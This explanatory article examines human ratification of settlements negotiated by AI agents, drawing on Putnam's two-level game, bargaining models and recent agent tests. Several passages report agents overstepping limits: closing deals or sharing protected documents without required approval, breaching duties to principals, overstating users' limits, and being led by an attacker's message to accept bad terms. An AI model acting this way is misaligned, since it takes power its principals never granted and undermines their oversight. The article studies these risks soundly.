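# Requiring human ratification of settlements negotiated between AI systems

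## What does it mean for humans to ratify a deal between AI systems?

Human ratification is a proposed safeguard for settlements that AI agents negotiate with one another on behalf of people or firms. AI agents are programs built on language models that plan and act with little supervision. *Ratification* here means approval by the person or body an agent represents, and no agreement takes effect until a human on each side has given it. The practice is old in diplomacy and labour relations, where envoys and union officers bring home agreements that a legislature or a membership can refuse, but applying it to AI negotiators is new.

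The *principal* is the person, firm or state being represented. The *negotiator*, here usually an AI agent, bargains with the other side on the principal's behalf. The *ratifier* is the human or body that can approve or reject the negotiated text. A customer whose agent haggles with an airline over a refund is both principal and ratifier. Companies more often leave the decision to a manager or the board, and states leave it to the legislature or, in a referendum, the electorate.

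### Firm A and firm B

Suppose firm A claims damages from firm B. Both expect a court to award $5 million, and a trial would cost each of them $1 million. In court, A would net $4 million and B would lose $6 million, so both gain from any settlement between those amounts.

If the firms settle for S million dollars, A gains S − 4 million dollars compared with a trial, and B gains 6 − S million. These gains add up to $2 million for any S, because settling saves $2 million in trial costs. If the firms fail to settle, they waste that money. The settlement amount only determines how they divide the saving. At $5 million each firm gains $1 million, while at $5.8 million A gains $1.8 million and B gains $0.2 million. Real disputes are messier, since the parties rarely expect the same award and often care about more than money.

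### From instructions to effect

Under a ratification rule, A's managers tell their agent what they want, which documents it may share and the lowest payment it may accept. B's managers give their agent similar instructions. The agents exchange offers until one accepts the other's standing offer, say $5 million payable in thirty days. This provisional text binds nobody until a human at A and a human at B both approve it. If they do, B owes the money and A drops its claim. If either refuses, the agents go back to bargaining or the firms go to court.

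Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, built most of this sequence into a test environment called PRESENT. Each agent with a user first consults that user over a private channel. The agents then take turns, and on each turn an agent can send a proposal, ask its user a question or accept the standing proposal. When a user is present, an accepted proposal becomes a deal only if the user consents. If the user declines, the bargaining continues. If the turns run out without a deal, both sides get nothing.

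PRESENT differs from the full rule in that only one of the two parties in its main comparison has a user, so only one side ratifies. The user never sees the agents' messages to each other and has to rely on the agent's report. This will probably also be true of real arrangements, since a board that read every message before voting would save little work by delegating.

### How much authority the agent holds

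A principal can give an agent full power to bind, a mandate with limits, or power only to propose. With full power to bind, the agent's acceptance is final, so if A's agent accepts $4.1 million, A has settled for that amount. Agents in the office marketplace in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had this power and closed sales without asking their humans to sign off. Unchained's *ClawBank and Shodai Say Two AI Agents Have Signed the First Ricardian Contract* reports a commercial example. By the two companies' account, ClawBank's agents negotiated scope, price, deadlines and acceptance terms, signed through an ordinary e-signature service, and linked the signed document to a smart contract, a program that carries out agreed steps.

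A *mandate* is authority, given before the negotiation, to accept any terms within stated limits. A's board might authorise any settlement of $4.8 million or more. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tests agents on a version with two thresholds. The agent may accept alone at or above the upper threshold and may never accept below the lower one. Offers in between fall in an "ask me first" band, where the agent needs prior approval. If A's board set the thresholds at $5.2 million and $4.2 million, an offer of $4.9 million would go to the board. In 30% of Liu's situations, the principal tightens the lower limit partway through, and an agent that then settles at the old limit has exceeded its authority.

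A limit written into an agent's instructions works only when the agent follows it. Across the 17 open-weight models that Liu tested, agents closed a deal or shared a protected document without the required approval in 2% to 23% of episodes, depending on the model. Liu switched the models' step-by-step reasoning off or set it low, so stronger configurations may do better.

An agent with power only to propose can bring back a draft but cannot commit its principal to it. *Human approval for AI agent actions*, Safe's guide to shared cryptocurrency accounts, shows how to build this limit into the account. The AI agent is one of several signers (the guide recommends thresholds of two out of three, three out of five or five out of seven), so no payment goes through until at least one human has signed. Someone who tricks the agent into proposing a bad payment still has to get a person to approve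 it. A ratification rule gives both sides' agents this third kind of authority. However, a private limit on an agent's power may not hold against the other side, because the law also recognises ostensible authority, which *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes as arising where the principal's words or conduct led a third party reasonably to rely on the agent's power.

A *veto window* is a fixed period after which an agreement takes effect unless a human has objected. If the agents settle at $5 million on Monday with a 48-hour window, and neither board objects by Wednesday, the deal is final. Under ratification, the same silence would leave the firms with no deal. The closest example in a technical proposal is the IETF draft *ADRP* (2026), which covers disputes over the work of AI agents and includes "Silence equals approval" among its design principles.

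### One settlement, many actions

Ratifying a settlement also differs from approving each action an agent takes. A bargaining agent sends offers, shares documents and looks up prices, and if it needed permission each time, A's lawyer would have to approve every counteroffer. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes permissions of this kind in the company's own products and acknowledges that users sometimes stop paying attention to the prompts when a task needs dozens of actions. Anthropic's remedy for coding work is Plan Mode, in which the user approves the whole plan before the agent starts.

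Ratification comes at the end of a negotiation, once the terms are known and the other side has accepted them. It can therefore stop a bad price but not a leak. If A's agent reveals that A would take $4 million, A's board can refuse the resulting text, but B still knows the figure. Liu measured the effect of such a disclosure with a rule-based agent that otherwise captured 0.70 of the available surplus. Adding one sentence that stated the agent's limit cut its share to zero. The loss was that large because Liu scripted the counterparty to offer exactly the disclosed limit and hold there, but even against a softer opponent, the harm would come before the vote.

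### The two-level game

The standard account of bargaining under ratification is the *two-level game*, which the political scientist Robert Putnam described in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988). At Level I, the negotiators reach a tentative agreement. At Level II, each side's constituents decide separately whether to ratify it. Putnam meant the account to cover union and management representatives and coalition leaders as well as governments. He first assumes that a negotiator has no preferences of his own and simply seeks a deal his constituents will like, then later relaxes that assumption. AI agents are supposed to be negotiators of this kind, though Liu's results give some reason to doubt that they already are.

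Putnam uses "ratification" for any Level II decision, formal or informal, that an agreement needs. If unions in a debtor country refuse to cooperate with an austerity programme their government has agreed with the IMF, ratification has failed even without a vote. He also warns against treating negotiation and ratification as strictly successive stages, because the expected ratification decision shapes the negotiations. For example, the American and Iranian governments both seemed to favour trading arms for hostages, but their negotiations collapsed as soon as they became public.

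Both sides must ratify the identical text, so a ratifier can only accept or reject it, and an amendment counts as a rejection unless the other side accepts it. The software described in IAB Tech Lab's *Approval Rules*, written for advertising sellers, lets a human reviewer approve, reject or "counter" a deal. In the documentation's example, a publisher's employee finds the price too low and asks for $38 per thousand views and at least two million views. This counter is a new offer to the buyer's side, so it reopens the bargaining.

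A side's *win-set* is the set of agreements its ratifier would approve. If A's board cares only about money, its win-set is every settlement above $4 million. B's is every settlement below $6 million, so the two overlap between those figures. If A's board is angry with B and will not sign for less than $5.5 million, the overlap shrinks to between $5.5 million and $6 million. If the board insists on $6.5 million, the overlap disappears and the firms go to trial, although a $5 million settlement would have left both richer.

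Putnam argues that larger win-sets make agreement more likely, other things equal. Before the Falklands war, for example, the British or Argentine government rejected several tentative agreements for domestic reasons. He also argues that the relative size of the win-sets affects who gets the better terms, because a negotiator with a larger one has more room to concede. The *Schelling conjecture*, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, is that a negotiator gains from being visibly bound by a ratifier who is hard to satisfy. A's agent would use this tactic by pointing to the board's minimum of $5.5 million.

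*Involuntary defection* happens when a negotiator means to keep an agreement but can't because its own side's ratifier rejects it. For example, the agents settle at $5 million, A's agent reports the deal in good faith, and A's board votes it down. Putnam's example is the Kennedy Round of trade talks, where American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress failed to ratify the change. *Voluntary defection* happens when a party deliberately abandons an agreement it could have kept. For example, B's board approves the $5 million and B has the cash, but B refuses to pay.

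Voluntary and involuntary defection can be hard to tell apart, and Putnam notes that a negotiator may try to pass off the first as the second. B could let its agent settle at $5 million, have the board "reject" the text, and reopen at $4.6 million. Using AI agents probably makes the other side more suspicious of a rejection. A president and a senate are separate powers, but a firm's board may both instruct the agent and vote on the deal it brings back, so the other side has less reason to believe that the refusal was out of the firm's hands.

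Failed ratification also depends on negotiators not knowing what ratifiers will accept. Putnam observes that negotiators who knew both win-sets with certainty would never propose an agreement that a ratifier would reject. If an agent knew exactly what its board would sign, the vote would be a formality. The vote matters to the extent that the agent is wrong about what its ratifier will accept, or does not act on what it knows.

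### Who has proposed human approval

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) recommend human review at the end of a negotiation. They had 216 people play a three-player trading game and ran the same games with language models and with a purpose-built statistical program. In the medium-difficulty version, language models captured 62% of the maximum possible gains and humans 59%, but humans tended to propose even swaps, while the models often offered more than they asked for. Because the totals hid this difference, the researchers imagine a hybrid system in which "Humans as reviewers can then evaluate the final decisions" to see that they suit the social context. They did not test such reviewers, and their models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, date from 2024.

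Developers mostly ask for human control in general terms. In a footnote to its account of the marketplace without sign-offs, Anthropic says the set-up "doesn't reflect how we think agents should be deployed in the real world", but it does not describe an alternative there. IAB Tech Lab, a standards body for the advertising industry, comes closer to the rule because its software keeps a whole deal pending until a named person decides.

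*CHEQ* (Rosenberg, White and Jennings, 2025) proposes an internet protocol through which humans confirm "decisions and actions proposed by AI Agents" before anyone acts on them. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The IETF lists the draft as expired and with no publication stream, so it is not a standard and has no official endorsement. ADRP is also a draft.

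Lawyers have treated this as a question of authority. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) recommends that users grant "clearly defined authority from the outset", as banks require explicit authorisation for particular transactions, but this is a mandate rather than ratification. NetLaw's *AI Negotiates, Humans Decide* describes ratification in its title, but its example, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, involved no negotiation. Tax authorities used automated risk profiles, and many families had to repay large sums without an individual assessment.

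A full ratification rule would go further than these schemes by requiring a human on each side to approve the entire settlement before any of it took effect. Safe and IAB Tech Lab put the human check on one side of a transaction, Rosenberg and colleagues ask for confirmation of an agent's decisions and actions, and Stanford Law School asks for limits set in advance.

All of these proposals concern software, commerce or administration. For treaties between states, part of the rule already exists. The American constitution requires a two-thirds vote of the Senate, and a treaty drafted by an AI agent would need the same vote. The rule is harder to apply to less formal bargains. At the Bonn summit of 1978, Putnam's main case, Germany promised a fiscal stimulus worth 1% of its national product and President Carter promised to free domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. Carter's own administration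 argued over that pledge the following winter, and he carried it out by administrative decision. If AI agents had negotiated the Bonn package, a ratification rule would first have had to specify whether the leader, the cabinet or the legislature must approve it.

### The case for the rule and the case against it

The first argument for ratification is that the principal has to live with the terms. If an attacker's message led A's agent to accept $3 million, A would be $1 million worse off than after a trial, but a board with a veto could refuse the deal and lose little but time. Errors of this general kind are common in current tests. Of all the agreements that Liu's models reached, 48% breached at least one duty to the principal, such as staying within authority or keeping a confidence, and a count of closed deals would not have shown which ones. Ratification does not depend on the agent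 obeying its instructions, because the agent can never bind the principal. It also makes a named person answerable for the result and lets the principal respond to facts that emerged after it instructed the agent.

But each ratifier is one more person who can block a worthwhile deal. If the agents settle at $5 million and one board refuses out of pique, the firms together lose $2 million that they would have saved if the agents had full power to bind them. Approval also takes minutes or hours even for the simple payments in Safe's guide, and longer if it has to wait for a board meeting. Ratification may also fail as a check, because a ratifier who knows only what the agent has reported may approve a bad deal in good faith, and one who faces dozens of requests may stop reading them. The veto also gives each side a respectable excuse to reopen a deal it regrets. Critics can add that a well-drawn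 mandate would let the principal rule out the worst outcomes in advance and leave the rest to the agents.

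## Does a human veto help an AI negotiator get better terms?

A ratifier can help a negotiator before any vote takes place, as Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In a passage Putnam quotes, Schelling wrote that a negotiator's power often rests on "a manifest inability to make concessions and meet demands". His example was a US executive branch that must negotiate within legal limits. If Congress clearly will not reconvene in time to change the law, foreign negotiators can see that asking for more is pointless.

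Putnam applied the idea to ratifiers who vote. During the Panama Canal talks, the American Secretary of State warned the Panamanians several times that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty, and President Carter wrote to Panama's leader, Omar Torrijos, that further concessions would put ratification at risk. In 1986, when House and Senate negotiators had to agree on one tax bill, Congressman Rostenkowski had firmer control of the House delegation, so he could have won approval for a wider range of bills. By Putnam's account, this weakened his bargaining position and is why the final bill was closer to the Senate's version.

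An AI agent that can only propose terms can use the same argument. Its low rank may even help, because it has no favours or goodwill to use in getting a deal approved. Putnam remarks that a country might bargain better if its chief negotiator were "a mere clerk", because a head of government can use both to get a deal through at home.

### A minimum that the other side knows

In the lawsuit between firms A and B, an even split of the $4–6 million range gives a settlement of $5 million. If B knows that A's board will refuse anything below $5 million, the range shrinks to $5–6 million, and an even split gives $5.5 million. The board's veto gains A $500,000, even though A's case in court is no stronger.

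However, this result assumes that the agents split whatever range is left. Many formal models instead use the Nash bargaining solution, which selects the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. At a settlement of S million dollars, A gains S − 4, because a trial would give it $4 million whatever minimum its board sets, and B gains 6 − S. The product (S − 4)(6 − S) is largest at S = 5. The board would approve $5 million anyway, so its minimum changes nothing. A minimum of $5.4 million would move the settlement to $5.4 million. In these models, a veto helps only if the ratifier would reject the deal that the negotiators would otherwise make.

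The $5.5 million figure reappears if A's board really considers a trial as good as a $5 million payment, perhaps because it wants a public judgment. A then gains only S − 5 from settling, and the product peaks at S = 5.5. But if B's agent offers exactly the board's minimum and goes no higher, as the scripted counterparty did in Liu's test, A gets $5 million, so the same known limit can be worth half a million dollars or nothing.

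### When B's board has a limit too

A full ratification rule also gives B's humans a veto. If the agents split the remaining range evenly, B's ceiling reduces A's gain and can eliminate the range.

| A's board refuses less than | B's board refuses more than | Range both would approve | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 million | $6 million | $4–6 million | $5 million |
| $5 million | $6 million | $5–6 million | $5.5 million |
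| $5 million | $5.5 million | $5–5.5 million | $5.25 million |
| $5 million | $5 million | exactly $5 million | $5 million |
| $5 million | $4.8 million | none | trial |

If B's board sets a ceiling of $5 million, it cancels A's whole advantage. The firms settle for the same amount as they would have without strict boards, but that is now the only amount both boards will accept. If either board is even slightly stricter than its agent believed, the firms go to trial. With a ceiling of $4.8 million, they are certain to go to trial.

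Putnam imagines the same sequence, in which a side improves its terms by requiring a larger majority for ratification, is "emboldened by this success" to require unanimity, and suddenly finds itself in deadlock.

### Voting rules within one side

Suppose A's board has five directors, whose personal minimums are $4.2 million, $4.6 million, $5 million, $5.4 million and $5.8 million. A simple majority will approve any settlement of at least $5 million. If A's rules require four votes, the effective minimum rises to $5.4 million, and if they require unanimity it rises to $5.8 million. If B's board will pay up to $6 million and the two sides settle halfway between that limit and A's minimum, A gets $5.5 million under majority rule, $5.7 million under the four-vote rule and $5.9 million under unanimity. But if B's board will pay no more than $5.6 million, the unanimity rule produces no deal, because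 one director blocks settlements between $5.4 million and $5.6 million that the other four would approve.

*Ratification Requirement and Bargaining Power* (Haller and Holden, 1997) models a group that bargains through an agent. In the model, requiring a supermajority to ratify the agreement can win the group a larger share of the surplus, but a minority may then reject a beneficial agreement.

A stricter voting rule can also lead to a worse offer. *Bargaining collectively*, a preliminary draft by Bond and Eraslan (2005), describes a company owner who makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer to a large group of creditors. If the creditors refuse, they liquidate the firm and get $100. If they accept, they get a share of a firm that is equally likely to be worth $100 or $200, and each creditor has only partial information about which. Under majority voting, a large group's votes combine this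 information well, so an offer of half the firm passes if the firm is worth $200 and fails if it is worth $100. The owner offers half, because only an offer of the entire firm would pass in both cases. The creditors end up with $100 either way.

Under unanimity, the creditors make more mistakes and always reject an offer of half. The owner therefore has to offer more, and Bond and Eraslan show that the creditors are better off even after allowing for their mistakes. But if the firm's lower possible value is $150, unanimity leaves the creditors worse off. Under majority voting, the owner would then offer two thirds of the firm, which always passes and earns him about $58 on average, compared with $50 from offering half. Under unanimity, the creditors now err toward accepting, and they accept an offer of less than two thirds. This problem could arise when a company's shareholders vote on a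 restructuring that AI agents negotiated, but not when a single manager holds the veto.

Members of a group may also gain unequally from a deal. Sethi and Yoo (2024), in *Group bargaining*, model two groups that divide a fixed surplus and then share it among their own members. A group gets a larger total share when it requires a larger supermajority, regardless of the group's size. The University of Utah's *Rules for effective intergroup bargaining* explains why with an imaginary treaty between the United States and Canada. If a simple majority of senators could approve the treaty, Canada could offer a deal that was good for only 26 of the 50 states. Under a two-thirds rule, the deal would have to satisfy 34 states, so Canada would have to concede more. A higher threshold also reduces inequality within the group.

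Sethi and Yoo find that delegation has the opposite effect. When only some members can influence the proposals, the others know they can't bring about a deal that suits them better, so they accept less and the group's total share falls. The 1944 water treaty between the United States and Mexico illustrates both effects. The United States gained a larger share of Rio Grande water, which only Texas could use, and gave Mexico more water from the Colorado River, which mostly served Californian farmers. Senator Tom Connally of Texas chaired the committee that handled important parts of the negotiation. But Mexico had limited room to play the states off against one another because the treaty needed the votes of 64 of the 96 senators.

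Delegation here means letting a few members shape the proposals, not handing the bargaining to software, but both could easily happen at once. Suppose three insurers share A's claim and only the largest writes the agent's instructions. The other two would probably approve a worse deal than if they had a say in them, and B could offer less overall.

### Hawkish legislatures and two-sided limits

Milner and Rosendorff (1997), in *Democratic Politics and International Trade Negotiations*, find that an executive negotiating a trade agreement can use the need for approval from a more protectionist legislature to extract concessions, but only if that legislature is not too hawkish. They also find that when an election leaves the executive unsure what the legislature will want, wider divisions between the two make failed ratification more likely and reduce the executive's influence over the foreign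 country, contrary to Schelling's conjecture.

Most early models put a ratifier on only one side. *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints* (Tarar, 2001) gives both negotiators one. If one side's constraint is high and the other's is low or medium, the first side does better than if neither had a constraint, and the second does worse. With incomplete information, the opposite can happen. Tarar also finds an equilibrium in which delay leaves both sides worse off than if neither had a ratifier. Tarar's model is closer to human ratification of AI settlements than the one-sided models, since both boards would vote and neither would normally publish its limit.

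Trade talks between the European Union and the United States resemble Tarar's case, because both sides have demanding procedures. Putnam notes that changes to Europe's Common Agricultural Policy required unanimous approval by the Council of Ministers, and that the separation of powers also limits what American negotiators can agree to. *Domestic and International Asymmetries in US-EU Trade Negotiations* (2000) attributes the EU's frequent successes in these talks to the bargaining power its institutions give its negotiators. That fits the conjecture, but case studies cannot show how the same talks would have gone under looser rules.

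### A ratifier who can wait for a better offer

In all of Putnam's examples of a useful veto, the ratifier would prefer no deal to some of the deals the negotiators might make. In Humphreys's model in *Strategic Ratification*, by contrast, every possible agreement is better for everyone than permanent disagreement, so a ratifier who compared each offer only with having no deal would approve everything. The ratifier can still help, because a rejection sends the negotiators back to the table instead of ending the talks.

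Agents for A and B take turns making offers. If one agent accepts the other's offer, A's board votes on whether to ratify it. If either the agent or the board rejects an offer, the turn passes to the other agent after a delay. Everyone prefers an earlier deal to the same deal later. Without the board's vote, B's agent would offer A just enough that A's agent gains nothing by waiting a round to make its own offer. With the vote, the offer must also be good enough that the board gains nothing by waiting. If the board minds delay less than A's agent does, B has to offer more.

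Humphreys gives a formula for a case in which the negotiators divide a sum of money and the ratifier receives a small part of its own negotiator's share. Let b be the fraction of a deal's value that B's agent keeps after one round of delay, and r the fraction that A's board keeps. If the board is more patient than A's agent, B's opening offer gives A's side this share of the surplus:

r(1 − b) / (1 − br)

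Without a ratifier, A's agent's own patience replaces r in the formula. Suppose a round of delay reduces a deal's value by 10% for each agent but by only 1% for A's board. Without the board's vote, B opens by offering A 47% of the $2 million surplus, a settlement of about $4.95 million. With the vote, B offers 91%, or about $5.82 million. The board would prefer either figure to a trial, so its win-set has not changed. B pays more because it expects the board to reject a lower offer and wait for the next one.

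In this example, the vote of A's board has no effect on the terms if the board is no more patient than A's agent or has no stake in A's share. AI agents are usually meant to want what their principals want. A perfectly faithful agent would already hold out for exactly as long as the board would, so the board's vote could not improve the terms. The vote would help more if the agent were too eager to close, for example because it had a limited number of turns. Qian and colleagues found that language models often offered more than they asked for in return, which suggests that some agents may be too eager.

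A strategic ratifier can also make both negotiators worse off. In another of Humphreys's examples, the negotiators bargain over two issues and both want as little as possible of the second, while the ratifier wants a lot of it. One negotiator needs the ratifier's vote and wins it by giving way on the second issue, which the other negotiator especially dislikes. Their payoffs fall from 10 and 9 without the ratifier to 9.7 and 8.3 with it. In the lawsuit, this might happen if A's board insisted on a lengthy joint statement that neither company's managers wanted.

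Humphreys finds that a negotiator gains from a ratifier who is more extreme on the issue that divides the two sides, but loses if the ratifier cares about something the other side can easily concede. If A's directors want an apology above all, B can apologise and pay less.

### Why the models disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what happens after a rejection. The ratifier compares the offer with having no deal if a rejection ends the talks, and with the next offer if it reopens them. Firm A's board can send the agents back to bargain when there is plenty of time before the trial, but on the eve of the trial a rejection ends the talks.

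The models also differ on whether a ratifier would ever prefer no deal. Tarar (2005), in *Constituencies and Preferences in International Bargaining*, finds that a nationally elected president benefits from a ratification constraint, while an executive in a parliamentary system can be worse off with one. Humphreys traces the harmful effect to an assumption that ratifiers receive their own payoff if they refuse a deal. When he removes that payoff, ratifiers in the parliamentary case have no effect. He also re-examines a 1994 model by Mo, in which a veto could hurt the home negotiator, and finds that the veto has an effect only if domestic rivals could take over the negotiating rather than just vote on the deal.

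Another difference is the rule for dividing the gains. Butler (2004), in *Modeling Compromise at the International Table*, argues that Milner and Rosendorff's use of the Nash bargaining solution rules out compromise that we should expect in real bargaining. This choice mattered in the lawsuit, where a $5 million minimum was worth half a million dollars under an even split of the remaining range and nothing under Nash's solution.

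None of these models exactly describes two AI agents with a human ratifier each. Humphreys's model has a ratifier on only one side, and everyone knows that ratifier's preferences. Still, the models support a limited version of the conjecture. A veto improves the terms if the ratifier is somewhat harder to satisfy than the negotiator and the other side knows this. It stops helping when the ratifier becomes so strict or unpredictable that deals fail.

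### What the other side must know and believe

A veto gives A leverage only if B's agent knows about it, believes that A's board will use it, and cannot get around it.

If a law or an industry rule required ratification of all settlements between AI agents, B's agent would easily know that A's board had a veto, but it would find it harder to learn the board's limit. Foreign negotiators could read the position of Schelling's executive in a statute, whereas a company's minimum is usually confidential. A's agent can announce a minimum whether or not it is the real one, and some agents overstate their users' limits. Putnam quotes a British diplomat who called complaints about domestic constraints "the natural thing to say" when a tough negotiation begins. If every agent makes such complaints, B's agent learns little from them.

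A ratifier can make the limit more credible by confirming it directly. Before the Bonn summit, Carter sent Senator Byrd to Bonn and then discussed his political problems at length with Chancellor Schmidt. This convinced Schmidt that Carter could not free oil prices at once but could by 1981. Putnam calls such a win-set "kinky", meaning the proposed deal is certain to pass but one slightly better for the other side is not. A director of firm A could do the same by writing to B that the board will sign at $5.5 million and refuse $5.3 million.

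Even a true message may not reach the other agent. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) considers advanced AI agents that can make commitments and verify each other's. One agent may deliberately close a channel that would reveal the other's commitments, to show that the other would gain nothing by committing first. DiGiovanni notes that this is risky because the other agent might do the same. B's managers could try this tactic today by telling their agent to disregard every claim about A's board.

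Whether B's agent believes a claimed minimum probably depends heavily on how A's board has voted before. Suppose A's agent claims a $5 million minimum, but B's agent estimates from A's past settlements that the board would approve $4.6 million with 90% probability. If a rejection led to a trial costing B $6 million, offering $4.6 million would cost B $4.74 million on average (0.9 × 4.6 + 0.1 × 6), which is less than the $5 million A demands. B should make the lower offer unless it thinks the chance of approval is below about 71%. A reputation for approving whatever the agent brings back would therefore destroy the board's leverage. So would clicking through approval requests without reviewing them, a habit Anthropic has acknowledged among its users.

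An AI counterpart could estimate what a company's humans will approve more systematically than most human negotiators do. Putnam reports that the negotiators at Bonn were usually wrong about one another's domestic politics. Software that had dealt with a company hundreds of times could keep a record of every proposal its humans approved or refused. However, a company that does refuse low offers would benefit from this record, because the counterpart could see that the company's limit was real.

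Doubt can also work against the side with the veto. If B is unsure that A's board will approve a settlement, a deal with A's agent is worth less to B, and B will want better terms to compensate. Putnam points out that B may even pretend to have such doubts. A's agent therefore has to convince B that the board will refuse $5.3 million but will certainly approve $5.5 million, which is hard if the board votes erratically.

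Finally, B may be able to get around the veto. Schelling's example depended on Congress being unable to meet in time, but a manager can often answer a message within minutes. If A's agent says that the board requires $5 million, B's agent can ask it to check whether the board would accept $4.9 million. In the PRESENT test environment, agents can ask their users such questions during the negotiation. The limit is firmer if the board meets only once a month or has bound itself not to reconsider, though delay then hurts A too.

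B's managers could also try to persuade A's directors directly, much as Japanese officials visit members of Congress to loosen constraints on an American administration. Or B could insist that A give its agent enough latitude to make a deal before the bargaining starts. Putnam describes both responses, and he thinks diplomats act rationally when they refuse to negotiate with a counterpart of lower rank. A company that buys supplies could likewise deal only with sellers whose agents can close a sale. B has less choice in a lawsuit, since only A can drop the claim.

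A human veto may also be less useful if agents can make credible commitments themselves. DiGiovanni suggests that fine-tuning could give an agent particular bargaining goals and that interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, might let others verify them. If B could check that A's agent would never accept less than $5 million, A would no longer need a strict board to make the claim credible. The model assumes that all commitments are fully credible and that the agents have no private information. Until such checks are possible, B may well find a director's word more convincing than an agent's.

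### If both sides choose strict ratifiers

A company that expects a strict ratifier to give it leverage has a reason to appoint one, and so does its opponent. Suppose each company can choose between a lenient ratifier, who approves anything better than a trial, and a strict one. A's strict ratifier rejects any settlement below $5.2 million, and B's rejects any above $4.8 million. The agents split whatever range both ratifiers would approve.

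If both ratifiers are lenient, the firms settle at $5 million and each gains $1 million compared with a trial. If only A's is strict, they settle at $5.6 million, so A gains $1.6 million and B gains $0.4 million. If only B's is strict, the gains are reversed. If both are strict, no amount is acceptable to both sides, so neither gains anything.

Each firm does better with a strict ratifier if its opponent's is lenient, but with a lenient one if its opponent's is strict, because settling for a gain of $0.4 million is better than going to trial and gaining nothing. Game theorists call this Chicken. The firms could end up with one strict ratifier and one lenient one, but both would like to be the strict side. If they choose without seeing each other's choice, there is also an equilibrium in which each firm picks a strict ratifier 60% of the time. Both are then strict in 36% of cases and go to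 trial, and each firm gains $0.64 million on average, less than it would if neither could choose a strict ratifier.

Milder limits would do less damage. If both strict ratifiers insisted only on an even division, the firms could still settle at $5 million. But each firm has an incentive to ask for a little more than half if it expects the other to give way, and neither knows exactly what the other's humans will accept, so their demands could still be incompatible. The same can happen between AI agents in DiGiovanni's model. If one commits to demanding half of a resource and the other to demanding 70%, bargaining fails and each takes the action it had planned for that case.

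The order of moves also matters. If B sees that A has already appointed a strict ratifier and cannot replace it, B's best reply is to be lenient. Each firm therefore wants to commit early and visibly, possibly before it knows what the other has done. AI agents could make this problem more common, because a company can apply one strict approval policy to thousands of negotiations at almost no extra cost.

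DiGiovanni also describes conditional commitments, in which an agent's demands depend on what the other agent has committed to. For example, A's board could insist on $5.2 million unless B's board had already committed to a lower ceiling. This would avoid the trial, but it would give B a strong reason to commit its board first.

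## When do human ratifiers reject a deal that both negotiators wanted?

On 1 March 2003, the Turkish parliament voted down a military agreement that its government had negotiated with the United States. The agreement would have let 62,000 American troops move through south-eastern Turkey to open a northern front against Iraq. Both governments had expected approval, and ships carrying 35,000 American soldiers were already waiting in the eastern Mediterranean. *Uncertainty and Ratification Failure* (Kibris, 2010) treats the vote as involuntary defection. The government had secured too little money for Turkey's expected losses, and too few guarantees about the Iraqi Kurds, to satisfy a majority.

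For an involuntary defection to happen, at least one negotiator has to be wrong about what a ratifier will accept.

### Which negotiator is wrong

Putnam allows for mistakes by either negotiator, since he thinks they often know little about domestic politics, "particularly on the opposing side". He also thinks negotiators are more likely to fail to get a deal ratified (involuntary defection) when their constituents would accept fewer possible deals (a smaller win-set).

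Iida (1993), in *When and How Do Domestic Constraints Matter?*, turned Putnam's account into a formal model and found that the effect of needing ratification depends heavily on who is unsure of the ratifier's limit. If only the foreign negotiator is unsure, this constraint may or may not improve the home negotiator's terms, but it does not make ratification difficult. If the home negotiator is also unsure, and so can misjudge the ratifier, ratification may fail. Even then, the constrained negotiator may do better on average than one without a ratifier.

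Suppose A's board will refuse anything below $5.2 million and B offers $5 million. If A's agent has the correct limit, it rejects the offer. The firms may still go to trial, but B has no reason to feel deceived. If the agent mistakenly puts the limit at $4.9 million, it accepts, B's managers start arranging the payment, and A's board then votes no. A trial would cost the same in both cases, but in the second B has seen A withdraw from an agreement.

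In Kibris's model, as in Iida's second case, neither the home negotiator nor the foreign one knows what the ratifier will accept. Negotiators may also misjudge the ratifier because the ratifier changes, through an election in Milner and Rosendorff's model or when new directors arrive during a long lawsuit.

Negotiators sometimes make rejection more likely themselves. Putnam notes that they can look firm to the other side by rallying their own supporters, for example with a strike vote, but that this can permanently harden the supporters' attitudes and make a later compromise difficult to ratify. If A's managers spend months telling shareholders that B owes at least $5.5 million, the shareholders may believe them and reject a settlement for less.

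### One final offer to a board with a secret limit

A simple version of the lawsuit shows what this uncertainty can cost. B's agent makes one final offer of x million dollars, and if A refuses it, the firms go to trial. A trial is worth $4 million to A and costs B $6 million. Without ratification, B's agent offers $4 million and A's agent accepts, since a trial would bring A no more.

Now A's board must approve. It has a minimum of its own, and all that B knows is that this minimum is equally likely to lie anywhere between $4 million and $6 million. An offer of x therefore passes with probability (x − 4)/2. When it passes, B saves 6 − x compared with a trial, so B chooses x to maximise its average saving:

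(6 − x)(x − 4)/2

The maximum is at x = 5. A lower offer would save B more if it passed, but it would pass less often. B therefore offers $5 million, and the board refuses half the time.

| | Without the board's vote | With the board's vote |
|---|---|---|
| B's offer | $4 million | $5 million |
| Chance of a settlement | 100% | 50% |
| A's average result | $4 million | $4.5 million |
| B's average cost | $4 million | $5.5 million |
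| Average combined trial costs | nothing | $1 million |

A gains $500,000 on average and B loses $1.5 million. Together they lose $1 million on average, because half the time they spend $2 million on lawyers for a trial they could have avoided. A's managers would still want the board to have a vote, even knowing it would put them in court half the time. A ratification rule can therefore benefit one side while leaving the two sides together worse off.

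A benefits here only because its agent was in such a weak position without the board. If the agents would settle at $5 million with or without the board's vote, the vote doesn't change the price. It does lower A's average result from $5 million to $4.5 million and raise B's average cost from $5 million to $5.5 million, so both would be better off without it.

The size of the loss also depends on why the board refuses. The calculation values a trial at $4 million to A, so a board that turns down $5 million is giving up money. But the board may have good reasons to refuse, such as wanting a public judgment that deters other infringers. Suppose the board's minimum equals the true value of a trial to A. The board then refuses $5 million only when a trial is worth more than that to A, $5.5 million on average. In those cases, a settlement would have left the two firms together only $0.5 million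 better off on average. Since these cases arise half the time, the average loss is $0.25 million instead of $1 million.

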